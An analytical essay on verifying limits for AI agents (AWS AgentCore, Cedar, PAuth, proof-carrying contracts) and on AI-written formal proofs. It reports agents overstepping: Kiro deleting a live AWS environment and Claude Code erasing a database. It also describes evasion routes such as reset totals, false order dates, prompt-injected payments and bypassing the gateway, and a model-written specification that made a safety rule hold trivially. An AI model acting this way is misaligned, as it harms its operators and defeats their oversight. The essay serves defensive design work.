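AWS now supports a second policy language, Dogwood, that can take earlier actions into account. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of keeping a running total under a budget. The total covers one session, and the software that calls the gateway has to supply the session's identifier. If the agent could choose a new identifier, it could presumably reset the total. A customer could also start a new session by coming back the next day. The verified refund function can enforce this limit better, provided that it receives the correct total for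 the order. The gateway can still decide who may call that function.

### The two boundaries compared

| Premise | Nitro Isolation Engine | AgentCore Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | AWS has verified the creation of virtual machines, but assumes that the hardware works | The shop's records must be correct |
| Complete mediation | The engine controls the translation tables, and the processor applies them to each memory access | The shop must route every tool through the gateway |
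| Sound check | Proved for the operations covered so far | The shop chooses the rules, and a solver looks for general faults such as conflicts |
| Expected effects | Proved for the verified code, if the compiler and the processor model are right | Each tool must do what its description says |
| No tampering | The engine keeps control of the tables, and the hypervisor has lost its direct access | The gateway runs outside the agent, but the shop must not let the agent change the rules |
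| No interference | AWS has proved its locks correct, using separate tools | The tools must handle simultaneous requests |

AWS could prove so much about isolation partly because every customer wants the same property. It could write the specification once and spend years on the proof. But customers want different limits on their agents, so AWS supplies a language in which each customer states its own. AWS also designed the hypercalls itself, whereas an AgentCore customer may connect tools that AWS has never seen.

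The gap in the gateway's own code looks easier to close. Moon and Varshney verified the part of PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, that carries out the model's choices. The model can choose among four kinds of action. They proved that, whatever the model chooses, the verified part reads files only inside a specified folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. The proof doesn't cover the Python system that the compiled code runs on, and they recommend running the agent in a separate sandbox as well.

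Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow. In one configuration, the specification had a field for recording a sensitive action, but the model left the field empty, so the safety rule had nothing to restrict and held trivially. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks. A larger framework would need a better check for rules that never apply to anything.

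### Permissions for one action at a time

Even a sound limit can leave an agent with much more freedom than its user intended. If someone asks an agent to pay $100 and the limit is $500, the agent could pay $499. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that tries to permit only the actions that the user's request implies.

In their main example, a user with a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account asks an agent to pay off a quarter of the card's balance from the bank account, but only if the balance is more than $1,000. PAuth handles the request as follows:

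1. The user signs the request, so that the agent can't change it, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. The bank never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the rule that matters to each bank. Chase's rule is that it may pay Citi a quarter of the balance if the balance is over $1,000.
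4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that also records where the number came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and includes Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

If a malicious web page persuades the agent to pay $301, or to pay someone else, the call doesn't match the rule and Chase asks the user what to do. The bank's language model sees the signed request but not the web page, so the page can't mislead it.

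Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording, it let 71 tasks run without interruption and would have asked the user to approve a call in the other 29. One original task asked the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new amount. When the researchers made the wording fully explicit, all 100 tasks ran without interruption. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model.

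PAuth's perfect score against bad calls is not very surprising, because once it has the right rule, it compares each call with that rule exactly and rejects any call with a changed amount. The result therefore depends on translating the request into the right rule, and two of the authors checked the translations by hand. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation will usually block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's call by chance. That seems right for attacks, but if the agent and the bank's model misread a request in the same way, the agent's call will match the wrong rule and PAuth will allow it.

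*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the related concern that a manipulated request could itself be too broad. It also notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. PAuth's 29 interruptions are a useful start on this, though finding out how carefully people answer its questions would require testing the system with users.

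PAuth would help the shop's customers more than the shop. It could ensure that the agent requests the refund a customer asked for, but the customer might not be entitled to it. Sharma and colleagues expect organisations to keep fixed limits, such as Cedar rules, alongside PAuth.

In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) give the agent no standing permissions, which makes the boundary harder to bypass. When their system approves an action, it issues a temporary AWS credential that works only for that action on that resource. In a simulation of 10,000 requests, the system blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones, while a simpler policy check let 336 through. A standing credential in the simulation could change an average of 450 resources, compared with one for a temporary credential. Approvals took 58 milliseconds on average. He and Yu designed the unsafe requests themselves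 and caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended use.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses the premise that the check is sound. With Cedar, the shop has to find rules that preserve the property it wants. In the paper's system, people state the property itself, and the agent must submit each call with a proof that the call preserves it. A small checker runs the call only if the proof is valid. This applies proof-carrying code to single actions. In the paper's example, an AI agent that books travel may spend at most €2,000 in total. It can book a €900 hotel if it proves that the booking keeps the total within the budget, and nobody has to set a limit for each booking.

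Ciliberto and colleagues proved in Lean that such limits hold for any agent, as long as the descriptions of the tools are accurate and the agent can act only through those tools. Some conditions in their example need judgement, such as whether a hotel is good enough. For those, both parties agree in advance on a language model and a prompt, and the system treats the model's rating as correct. The proof guarantees that the agent books only hotels that the model rates at least 7 out of 10, but not that the ratings are accurate.

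## What a verified boundary leaves out

A proof about an agent's actions depends on many unproved assumptions, such as the accuracy of the hotel ratings. The boundary theorem guarantees a property whatever the model does, but people can still be harmed while the property holds. The damage may build up over several permitted actions, the facts a rule tests may be false, or the agent may act by a route that avoids the check. The permissions may also be wider than anyone intended, or a permitted action may break something nobody modelled.

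### Three refunds of $499

Suppose the shop wants a manager to approve refunds totaling more than $500 on one order, but its gateway permits any single refund under $500. An agent requests three refunds of $499 each on a $2,000 order.

| Request | Total refunded if the gateway checks each amount | Total refunded if it checks the running total |
|---|---|---|
| First $499 | $499 | $499 |
| Second $499 | $998 | $499, because the gateway refuses |
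| Third $499 | $1,497 | $499, because the gateway refuses |

The simpler rule limits each refund but not their total. To limit the total, the gateway must keep track of the amount already refunded, *S*, and permit a refund of *a* only if *S* + *a* ≤ 500. After the first refund, *S* is 499, so the agent can refund only one more dollar.

AWS's policy language Dogwood can keep such a total. According to InfoQ (2026), Dogwood calculates it from the history of the agent's calls and passes it to Cedar as another fact about the request. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that when a rule about an action checks the history of that same action, the history includes the current request. A shop that added the current refund amount, *a*, to such a total would count it twice and refuse a first refund of $300, because $300 + $300 exceeds the $500 limit.

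A Dogwood rule can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so an agent could still refund $499 on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Each authenticated caller also has a separate history, so three callers could each get $499 on the same order. If an administrator changes a Dogwood rule, AWS ends the open sessions and the totals start again from zero. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a defence against an agent resetting its own total. When the agent runs on AWS's runtime, a signed token carries the session's identifier, which the agent can't change. A limit for the life of the order still belongs in the refund function, which can use the total in the shop's own records.

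An agent's total spending is easy to calculate, but other sequences of actions are harder to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separates local violations, which are evident from a single call, from cumulative ones, which people can recognise only by also looking at earlier events. In one of AWS's examples, an agent is allowed to read a patient's records and to send messages to an outside service, but doing both could leak the records. A Dogwood rule can forbid outside messages for the rest of a session once the agent has read a record.

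That rule also blocks harmless messages. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes a finer version that labels each document on a scale from public to restricted and tracks the sensitivity of what the agent has actually opened. An agent that could have read confidential files but opened only public ones is not blocked.

### Facts that the agent supplies

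In another of AWS's examples, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. AWS writes that the gateway will deny any such refund. But the gateway reads the order date from the inputs to the refund tool, and the model writes those inputs. Suppose a customer who ordered on 10 January asks for a refund on 5 December, 329 days later. If the model gives the order date as 10 October, the gateway calculates 56 days and allows the refund. The model could make this error without malice, by misreading an email or accepting a wrong date from the customer.

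Let *d* be the date in the request and *D* the date in the shop's records. The rule guarantees that the gateway permits a refund only if *d* is at most 90 days ago, but the shop wants that limit to apply to *D*. The rule does not check that *d* equals *D*.

The model also writes the amount, but a limit on that does limit the money paid, because the refund tool pays whatever amount the request contains. The order date describes something that has already happened, so a limit on it only restricts what the model can claim.

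AWS recognises part of this distinction. It notes that a customer's tier, such as gold or platinum, comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, while order quantities and product types come from the model. It adds that the gateway will reject unexpected values. That is true of values that the rules forbid, but the gateway would accept a false date in October because the rules allow it.

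The simplest repair is to have the model supply only the order number and have trusted software look up the date. *NOMOS* (2026) makes this a general principle. Its gate decides each call using facts from real tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores the model's claims. A user's message is good evidence that they have confirmed a booking, but much weaker evidence of when they bought a television.

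Sometimes the agent has no way to know the relevant fact. For example, it may share a file without ever having seen anything to indicate that the recipient shouldn't read it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) proposes a system called Sentinel, which keeps a map of an organisation's people, files and other items, and facts about them, such as how sensitive each one is. Before the agent acts, Sentinel works out how the action would change the map and checks the result against seven rules. This is the kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues want, but it covers only one organisation, which makes it far easier to build.

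The records can be wrong. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the industry analyst Frank Dickson on limits that AWS concedes in its documentation for Greenlight. Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover that error. A rule written for one spelling of a value also doesn't cover another spelling.

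*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a data loss caused by bad records. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the software treated the live site as duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased a database that held years of course data. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from AWS. A rule that let the agent delete only duplicates would not have prevented this if the rule had relied on the same faulty setup.

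### Routes around the checkpoint

AWS says that its gateway's rules apply to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". That claim doesn't cover traffic that reaches tools by another route. Frank Dickson notes a similar limit for Greenlight, which checks permissions for the gateway that the customer names but does not confirm that the agent can't reach another.

An agent might cause a forbidden effect indirectly, through a second program, a password left within its reach, or another agent with different permissions. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that existing tests of such guardrails check only tool calls. It introduces a test in which the forbidden effect happens indirectly, and it enforces the rules in the operating system, which can observe an effect whichever program causes it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that tracks how events depend on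 one another across agents, so a rule can take into account what another agent did earlier.

Both move the boundary closer to where the harm would happen, which is generally the right direction. But someone still has to find every route. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, AWS could rely on the processor to check each memory access, while a shop that has added tools over many years may not have a complete list of them.

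### Kiro and the deleted environment

An AWS outage in December 2025 involved permissions that were too broad. The Financial Times reported it two months later, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let AWS's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

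Amazon replied in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in the post that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The newspaper reported a second outage involving a different AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

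According to the newspaper, Kiro made a bad decision. A boundary that prohibited deleting live environments would have stopped it if the boundary had covered everything Kiro could do. According to Amazon, the engineer's permissions were wrong, in which case a proof about the boundary would not have helped. AWS's authorization engine has such a proof. If it handled Kiro's request, it presumably applied the permissions correctly and allowed the deletion because the engineer's role permitted it.

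The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that permissions which are safe enough for people may be too wide for agents. An engineer may be able to delete a live system for years and never think of doing it, while an agent with the same role may see deletion as a reasonable way to fix a fault. Amazon is right that the role was the problem, and it says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. But the role was a bigger problem if its user was more likely to try everything it allowed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, which would give agents many more such roles.

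AWS already had solvers that can determine which roles can delete a system, but someone has to ask the question and know which systems matter. After the outage, Amazon instead required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer. A human reviewer might notice a danger that no rule covers, but reviewers also get tired, which is one reason AWS gives for using automatic limits.

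### A bug in someone else's database

A reader of Andrew Dickson's essay gave an example in which the permissions are right but the harm still happens. A C program can come with a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Suppose the program also sends ordinary requests over the internet, and a particular sequence of them would trigger an undiscovered bug in a server running MySQL 5.1.32, an old version of a common database. How could the programmer specify that the program must never send that sequence?

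The proof would have to show that no sequence of requests the program might send would damage any server that might receive it. The programmer has no list of the servers and no description of the bug. Proving that the program sends only valid requests wouldn't help, because the dangerous ones are valid. A proof that the program never affects anything outside itself would be enough, but such a program would be useless.

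The refund agent could do damage in the same way without exceeding its limit. Its refunds go to a bank, and some unusual but valid combination of them might crash the bank's old software.

Under Omohundro's plan to protect infrastructure, the owner of each server would prove that the server withstands every program, so programmers would not have to prove that their programs are harmless to every server. AWS did something close to this with the Nitro Isolation Engine. This makes the problem much more manageable, since each proof concerns one known system. But it protects only the systems whose owners do the work, and owners who still run old versions of MySQL are unlikely to be among the first to do it.

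### Removing harms without modelling them

There is still a good case for boundaries despite these examples, because a boundary can prevent a harm without modeling it. If the refund agent has no means of sending money abroad, the shop can rule out fraudulent transfers abroad without defining fraud. AWS's gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits, and Greenlight does the same for network destinations.

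Limiting which servers an agent can connect to helps even with the unknown database bug. An agent that can connect to only three servers can directly trigger bugs in at most those three. The shop still doesn't know whether they are safe, but nearly every other server is out of the agent's reach. The limit also blocks useful connections, so the argument for it is stronger for a refund desk than for an agent that does open-ended research.

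Engineers can also extend the model behind a boundary by adding running totals, looking up dates, labeling sensitive files and enforcing rules in the operating system, but each addition gives them more facts to keep correct. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the system returns "unknown" when its record of earlier events is incomplete. The paper also disclaims any formal guarantee for "unseen tools, unobserved side effects, or ambiguous policies".

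*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short Python checks on the arguments of a tool call and the contents of a database can even raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because an unnoticed wrong change can make the rest of a task impossible. If the refund agent cancels the wrong order, for example, it may have no way to restore the order.

But people usually extend a model only after they have thought of a problem. Greenlight can help with part of this. According to Frank Dickson, its solver checks every sequence of tool calls an agent could make, looking for one that breaks a rule. If the shop had limited total refunds on each order to $500, this search should find the three $499 refunds. It would not find them if the shop had limited only the size of each refund, because they would break no rule.

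Wheatley reports AWS's argument that companies need to test each rule only once because a proof covers every case. This is reasonable for the rule's logic, but the shop has good reason to keep testing its real systems, since a test might also reveal that the order date is false or that a forgotten tool bypasses the gateway.

### Digital, physical and social effects

Digital effects are the easiest to bring inside a boundary, because the software that causes them can also record them exactly. For example, a shop can keep the total refunded on an order in a database and check it before every refund. Many digital mistakes can also be reversed, as Grigorev's was.

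For physical effects, the boundary depends on sensors and people. The shop might permit a refund only after its warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. A proof could guarantee that the shop issues no refund before a scan, but it couldn't guarantee that the customer had put the product in the parcel.

In a more ambitious AWS example, an airline handles 100,000 rebookings a day, so an error rate of 1% could strand 1,000 travellers. As Faye (2026) reports in *AWS executives*, Greenlight suggested a rule against stranding anyone and then produced a proof of it. A formula for this rule can refer only to what the airline's software records, such as whether a passenger has a confirmed seat. A passenger can have a confirmed seat and still be stranded, because the new flight leaves in three days or the plane can't take off in snow. The rule could still be well worth having, because it might stop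 an agent from cancelling people's seats before finding them new ones.

Social effects are the hardest, and Andrew Dickson's doubts about modelling the world apply most strongly to them. The refund agent can do harm just by talking. It might persuade a customer to give up a refund the shop owes, or persuade a manager to approve one the shop doesn't owe. In the first case, the agent never calls the refund tool, so the gateway has nothing to check. In the second, the gateway could confirm that the manager approved the refund, but not that the agent had told the manager the truth. The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda told CBINEWS that a finance department can cap refunds, but that people have to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

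Even coding agents have rules that concern only meaning and have no effect that an operating system could observe. *ActPlane* left these out of its test, drawing the test's rules from 607 that an operating system could enforce.

### How much harm the rules could cover

A count of enforceable rules does not indicate how much harm a boundary would prevent, because people write rules about the dangers they have already thought of. In a better study, several companies would set the rules for their agents in advance and then record everything that went wrong over a year. They would have to include complaints from customers and other companies, since a gateway's logs don't include actions that bypassed it.

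Independent reviewers would then sort the incidents by cause: a rule that nobody had written, a false input, an action that bypassed the boundary, or a harm that no available rule could describe. They should also weigh the incidents by severity, because one deleted database can do more harm than a thousand wrong refunds.

The main difficulty would be hindsight, because after any incident somebody can think of a rule that would have prevented it. The reviewers should therefore run each proposed rule on the whole year's records and count how many legitimate actions it would have blocked. If a rule would have stopped Kiro's deletion but also half of the engineers' ordinary work, it doesn't show that the harm was preventable in practice.

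The worst harms may be too rare to appear in a year of records. To learn about those, companies could pay testers to do as much damage as possible to a copy of their systems, using only actions the rules permit.

Amazon could publish the permissions that Kiro had in December 2025 and the request that deleted the environment. Outsiders could then check whether a routine question to a solver, such as who can delete live systems, would have exposed the problem beforehand. If such questions would have exposed the problems behind most damaging incidents, companies could prevent much of the damage with better rules for the boundaries they already have. Proofs about those boundaries would address only a small part of the damage if most of it came from what agents told people or happened in other companies' systems.

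## Whether AI-written proofs remove the cost that limited AWS

AWS has verified only a small part of its software, largely because proofs took specialists so long. The authorization engine took four years, and the Nitro Isolation Engine needed about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. Outside AWS, the engineers who verified the seL4 kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C, according to *zstd lean* (2026).

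AI can now write proofs about many short programs for less than a dollar each. How much this would save AWS depends on what share of a project's effort goes into proofs. If seL4's proofs had taken no time, the project would have taken about a tenth as long. But on AWS's authorization engine, testing took about as much effort as the specification, the code and the proofs combined, so eliminating the proof work would have saved less than half the total effort.

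### Specification in, code and proof out

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe a simple loop for producing verified code with a language model:

1. The model receives a formal specification, with gaps where the code and the proof belong.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. Ordinary software inserts the answer into the original file, so that the model can't alter the specification, and rejects known tricks for switching off the checker.
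4. The checker accepts the file or returns error messages.
5. If the file fails, the model reads the errors and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

Suppose the online shop needs a program that adds up the earlier refunds on an order. In Dafny, the specification could be:

```
function Sum(s: seq<nat>, n: nat): nat
  requires n <= |s|
{ if n == 0 then 0 else Sum(s, n - 1) + s[n - 1] }

method Total(refunds: seq<nat>) returns (t: nat)
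  ensures t == Sum(refunds, |refunds|)
```

The function defines the sum of the first *n* numbers in a list. The last line requires the program, Total, to return the sum of the whole list, whose length Dafny writes as |refunds|. The model might first answer with an ordinary loop:

```
{
  t := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < |refunds|
  {
    t := t + refunds[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

This code is correct, but Dafny reports that it can't prove the "ensures" line. Lists can have any length, so Dafny can't try every possible run of the loop. It relies on invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass, and the model has not supplied any. On its second attempt, the model adds two of them just below the "while" line:

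```
    invariant i <= |refunds|
    invariant t == Sum(refunds, i)
```

Dafny then uses an SMT solver to check three things, and it accepts the program because all three are true. First, the invariants hold at the start, because *t* and the sum of no refunds are both zero. Second, each pass preserves them, because it adds the same refund to both sides of the second invariant. Third, when the loop ends, *i* equals the length of the list, so *t* is the sum of the whole list.

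Whole numbers in Dafny have no upper limit, so the proof would not cover a version of the program that stores the total in 32 bits. A specification for that version would have to deal with overflow, and the proof would be harder.

Even fairly small models can often find such invariants. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines freely downloadable models with a conventional verifier and runs entirely on one local machine. With the best model, the system solved 431 of 499 problems (86%) that required invariants for C programs. A company could therefore get this help without sending its code to an AI provider.

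### How quickly the scores rose

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from existing verification tests, programming problems and the documentation of mathematical libraries. People wrote some of the specifications in logic, and language models translated others from English or another formal language. In September 2025, the nine models they tested together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

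The models could usually write the code but often failed to prove it correct. Lean was the hardest, probably because most of the Lean in their training data was mathematics. Verus was harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must account for the fixed-size numbers that real machines use.

The Lean score was soon out of date. In an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks, leaving out groups whose specifications came from less reliable sources, such as machine translations of English documentation. With five attempts and no extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, barely more than GPT-5 had in 2025. Yao then let it reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. The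 early scores had therefore reflected the simple loop as much as the models' ability.

The ten-call run on all 423 tasks cost about $65, or 15 cents a task, assuming ideal reuse of stored text. The 50-call run used about twice as many tokens, the chunks of text that AI companies charge for, but a solved task still probably cost well under a dollar.

In October 2026, a team mostly from AWS reported better results still in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). Their system, EasyProver, runs Anthropic's Fable 5 model without extra training. An agent can split a proof into smaller statements and give them to other agents, which work separately and return only what they find. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. EasyProver also tries to prove statements false, which can save engineers from working for hours on a goal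 before realising that it isn't true, a frustration that *zstd lean* describes.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Earlier score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs | Restore missing hints for the verifier | 68% (2024) | 89% (2025) |
| Vericoding, 423 tasks in Lean | Write the code and the proof | 22.5% (2025) | 95.0% (May 2026) |
| Verina, 189 tasks in Lean | Prove a statement about existing code | 4.9% (2025) | 100%, including refutations (October 2026) |
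| NTP4VC, 600 statements from industrial verification | Prove each statement | 3.0% | 99.5%, including nine refutations (October 2026) |

The Dafny and Verus results of September 2025 probably understate what current models can do, given how much results in Lean have improved since. But DafnyBench is the easiest kind of test in the table. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that it tests local repairs to a proof, and doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a specification or construct proofs within a large codebase.

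High scores also depend on the quality of the specifications. In a sample of successful answers, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications to be too weak and another 15% to be poor translations. Nearly a quarter of the sampled answers therefore proved something other than what the task's designers intended.

### Olympiad problems and ordinary loops

Proof search has improved quickly on competition mathematics. In August 2025, a specialised system had solved just over half of the problems from the Putnam, a hard contest for American undergraduates. By autumn 2026, EasyProver had proved 669 of 672 Putnam problems and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean's small core checked all of EasyProver's proofs. Cook and his colleague Shawn Bice told Computer Weekly that training on Lean proofs has helped models reach correct solutions to research-level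 problems.

A proof about a program is a mathematical proof like any other, so these results make it hard to argue that proofs of software require insight that AI lacks. But someone had already stated each contest problem precisely, and usually briefly. Proofs about programs also involve many tedious details, and EasyProver did much worse when Ganguly and colleagues tested it on such proofs.

For this test, called AEGIS, an AI agent solved programming-contest problems in Rust. A tool named Aeneas translated the programs into Lean, including their fixed-size numbers and every way the programs could fail. Another agent wrote statements about what the programs should do. EasyProver had half an hour for each statement and proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7%). It proved 84% of the statements about special cases but only 31% of the explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and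 guarantees.

One 67-line program sorts the numbers at even positions in a list in one direction and those at odd positions in the other. EasyProver needed a 336-line Lean file for its proof, although the theorem guarantees only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, not that the list is sorted. For a 66-line program that uses merge sort, a standard method, EasyProver couldn't even prove that it always finishes without an error.

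A longer time limit or a newer model would probably improve these results, and the other rows of the table show how quickly results can improve. But AEGIS is closer to AWS's needs than the Olympiad is. For example, the production version of Cedar is written in Rust, while the proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean. In the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026), who leads formal-verification teams at AWS, reports that AWS compares the two versions on about 100 million random tests every night. If AI could reliably prove theorems about translated Rust, AWS could replace much of that testing with a proof.

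### What AWS has done with AI-assisted proofs

AWS calls Aurora's segment repair protocol its most durability-critical distributed protocol. Cook and Bice report that one scientist used a language model with Lean to prove it correct "in a fraction of the time it would have taken manually".

When Computer Weekly asked how much faster the work had been, Leonardo de Moura replied that verifying a protocol of this complexity used to take perhaps ten times as much effort as writing it, but he gave no measured time for this proof. The claim is believable given the test scores, but outsiders can't tell whether the scientist needed days or months, or how long it took to describe the protocol before the proof began. The proof also concerns the protocol, and AWS hasn't said that it covers the code that runs the protocol. Code can depart from a correct design, as the October 2025 outage showed.

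Pant reports that AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean in about a week, with 32,000 lines of proof. Zlib suits this approach well because its main requirement fits in one line. Pant proposes that, in general, "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof".

This division takes the least work when the specification already exists, as it does when coding agents change verified components, the case Cook described to All Things Distributed. An agent may have to repair the proof, but nobody has to decide again what the component should do. AI has therefore made AWS's expensive early work more valuable.

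AWS hopes to extend verification to more languages with Strata, an open-source framework written in Lean. Verification tools usually work with only one or a few languages, which is partly why the authorization engine needed its own compiler. Strata translates programs from different languages into a common core language and passes the result to verification tools. Connecting five languages directly to four tools would take 20 translators, but with a common language it takes nine.

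Cook told Computer Weekly that Strata lets AWS verify properties of code that agents generate and run on their own. Strata's public version is at an early stage. It can turn programs into formulas for SMT solvers, but the notes for Pant's talk list broader proofs in Lean and links to model checkers as goals. The connection to CBMC, the checker AWS used for post-quantum cryptography, is experimental, according to Strata's language guide. Strata can already translate Python, a language coding agents often use, though its developers warn that updates may break existing work. Each translation must also preserve the original program's behavior, or AWS will prove theorems about a different program.

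### Dickson's fourth challenge

Andrew Dickson conceded that AI would help find proofs, and later events have removed any remaining doubts about that part of his challenge. He expected AI to help much less with models of the world and specifications, because human experts had already worked on them for so long.

The progress on proofs reveals a weakness in that reasoning. AI doesn't have to be wiser than the best experts to do far more than they have, since it can make thousands of attempts cheaply and in parallel. But this works so well for proofs because a checker grades each attempt almost at once. In EasyProver's set-up, a Lean server with its libraries already loaded answers in about 0.2 seconds. Scientists can't check a model of how a virus affects the human body this way. They have to compare its predictions with experiments, which take time and may be dangerous or impossible.

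Software specifications are somewhere in between, because people can test a specification against examples if they know the right answers. The tests of AI-written specifications described earlier are evidence that AI can help write them, but only for problems with clear requirements.

Scores on proofs are therefore poor evidence against Dickson's claim about modelling. A better test would have AI build models in a field that experts understand poorly, state each model's maximum error, and compare the predictions with new measurements. If the errors stayed within those limits, including in unusual conditions, Dickson's pessimism about models would look mistaken too.

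### The costs that remain

People still have to read the specifications, and AI may give them much more to read. Pant says that coding agents can produce hundreds or thousands of proposed changes a week. If 1,000 changes each came with a new specification that took five minutes to check, the reading would take 83 hours, or about a week's work for two people. Five minutes is optimistic for anything complicated, and people often approve wrong specifications even when they take their time.

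They also have to know what each proof assumes. A proof about one function may depend on an assumption about a library, or on one hidden in the proof of another function that the first never calls. Brugger and colleagues describe checking assumptions and specifications by hand as "error-prone and prohibitively expensive". Their tool lists the assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether they are true.

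Proofs need maintenance when the code or the tools change, and even small updates can cause trouble. Of the 161 tasks in CLEVER, a 2025 set of Lean problems, only 143 could be carried over to the version of Lean that EasyProver used a year later. AI should be good at this work, because it can use the old proof as a guide and test the repair with the checker. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues report that AI agents wrote thousands of lines of machine-checked code in tasks that included porting and refactoring, though they call their account anecdotal. Maintenance will probably be expensive mainly when a new feature changes the specification, since people then have to decide what the program should do.

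Old code may be the hardest of these problems. Companies run large amounts of software that nobody designed for verification, and a verified component has to exchange data with it. Most of the test problems don't include this difficulty. Bursuc and colleagues' tasks typically take fewer than 100 lines to solve. AEGIS uses single functions that store no data between calls, and it leaves out common features such as hash tables, which programs use to look up data quickly. The online shop's refund system would have to keep records, communicate with a bank and handle cases where the bank doesn't respond.

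AI could also help by translating the old code. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses agents to port whole programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and checks each port against the original. For single functions, it uses de Moura's suggested shortcut of treating the existing code as the specification for a faster version. A company would still have to connect a ported program to everything it hasn't translated.

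AI has made unverified code cheaper too. De Moura wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had used AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but AI could not yet prove it correct. Proof search has improved a lot since then. But if working code gets even cheaper, the share of software with a proof could fall while the number of proofs rises.

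### Jobs that explicit software can't do

Cheaper proofs help only with jobs that an explicit program can do. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that learned models will remain better at some jobs, such as judging complaints. The test results above don't weaken his objection, because in every test of code, a short, ordinary program could do the job and somebody had already stated in logic what it should do.

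Tegmark's answer is to have AI turn what a network has learned into code. He thinks most of the numbers in a large language model store facts rather than methods, so the part that needs proofs might be quite small. He compares networks with people, who can write a modest fraction of what they know as programs, and conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence.

If he is right, a future model could explain its skills far better than people can explain theirs. But so far the evidence comes from simple algorithms, such as adding binary numbers, where mathematicians already knew the method and could define a correct answer. A program extracted from a complaints model might be easier to inspect than the network, and engineers could prove that it never leaks a customer's address. But without a definition of fairness, they couldn't prove that it judges complaints fairly. Even a perfect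 method can also give bad answers if the stored facts are wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore means that easily written proofs can cover only some of an AI system's work, though still a lot of it. The shop's language model could read the complaint and pass the arithmetic, the records and the payment to verified programs, which it might have written itself. To test how much work explicit programs could take over, researchers could choose jobs that companies now give to learned models and ask AI to write the best explicit program for each. If those programs did nearly as well as the learned models on tasks such as reading complaints or recognising damaged goods in photographs, the objection would be much weaker.

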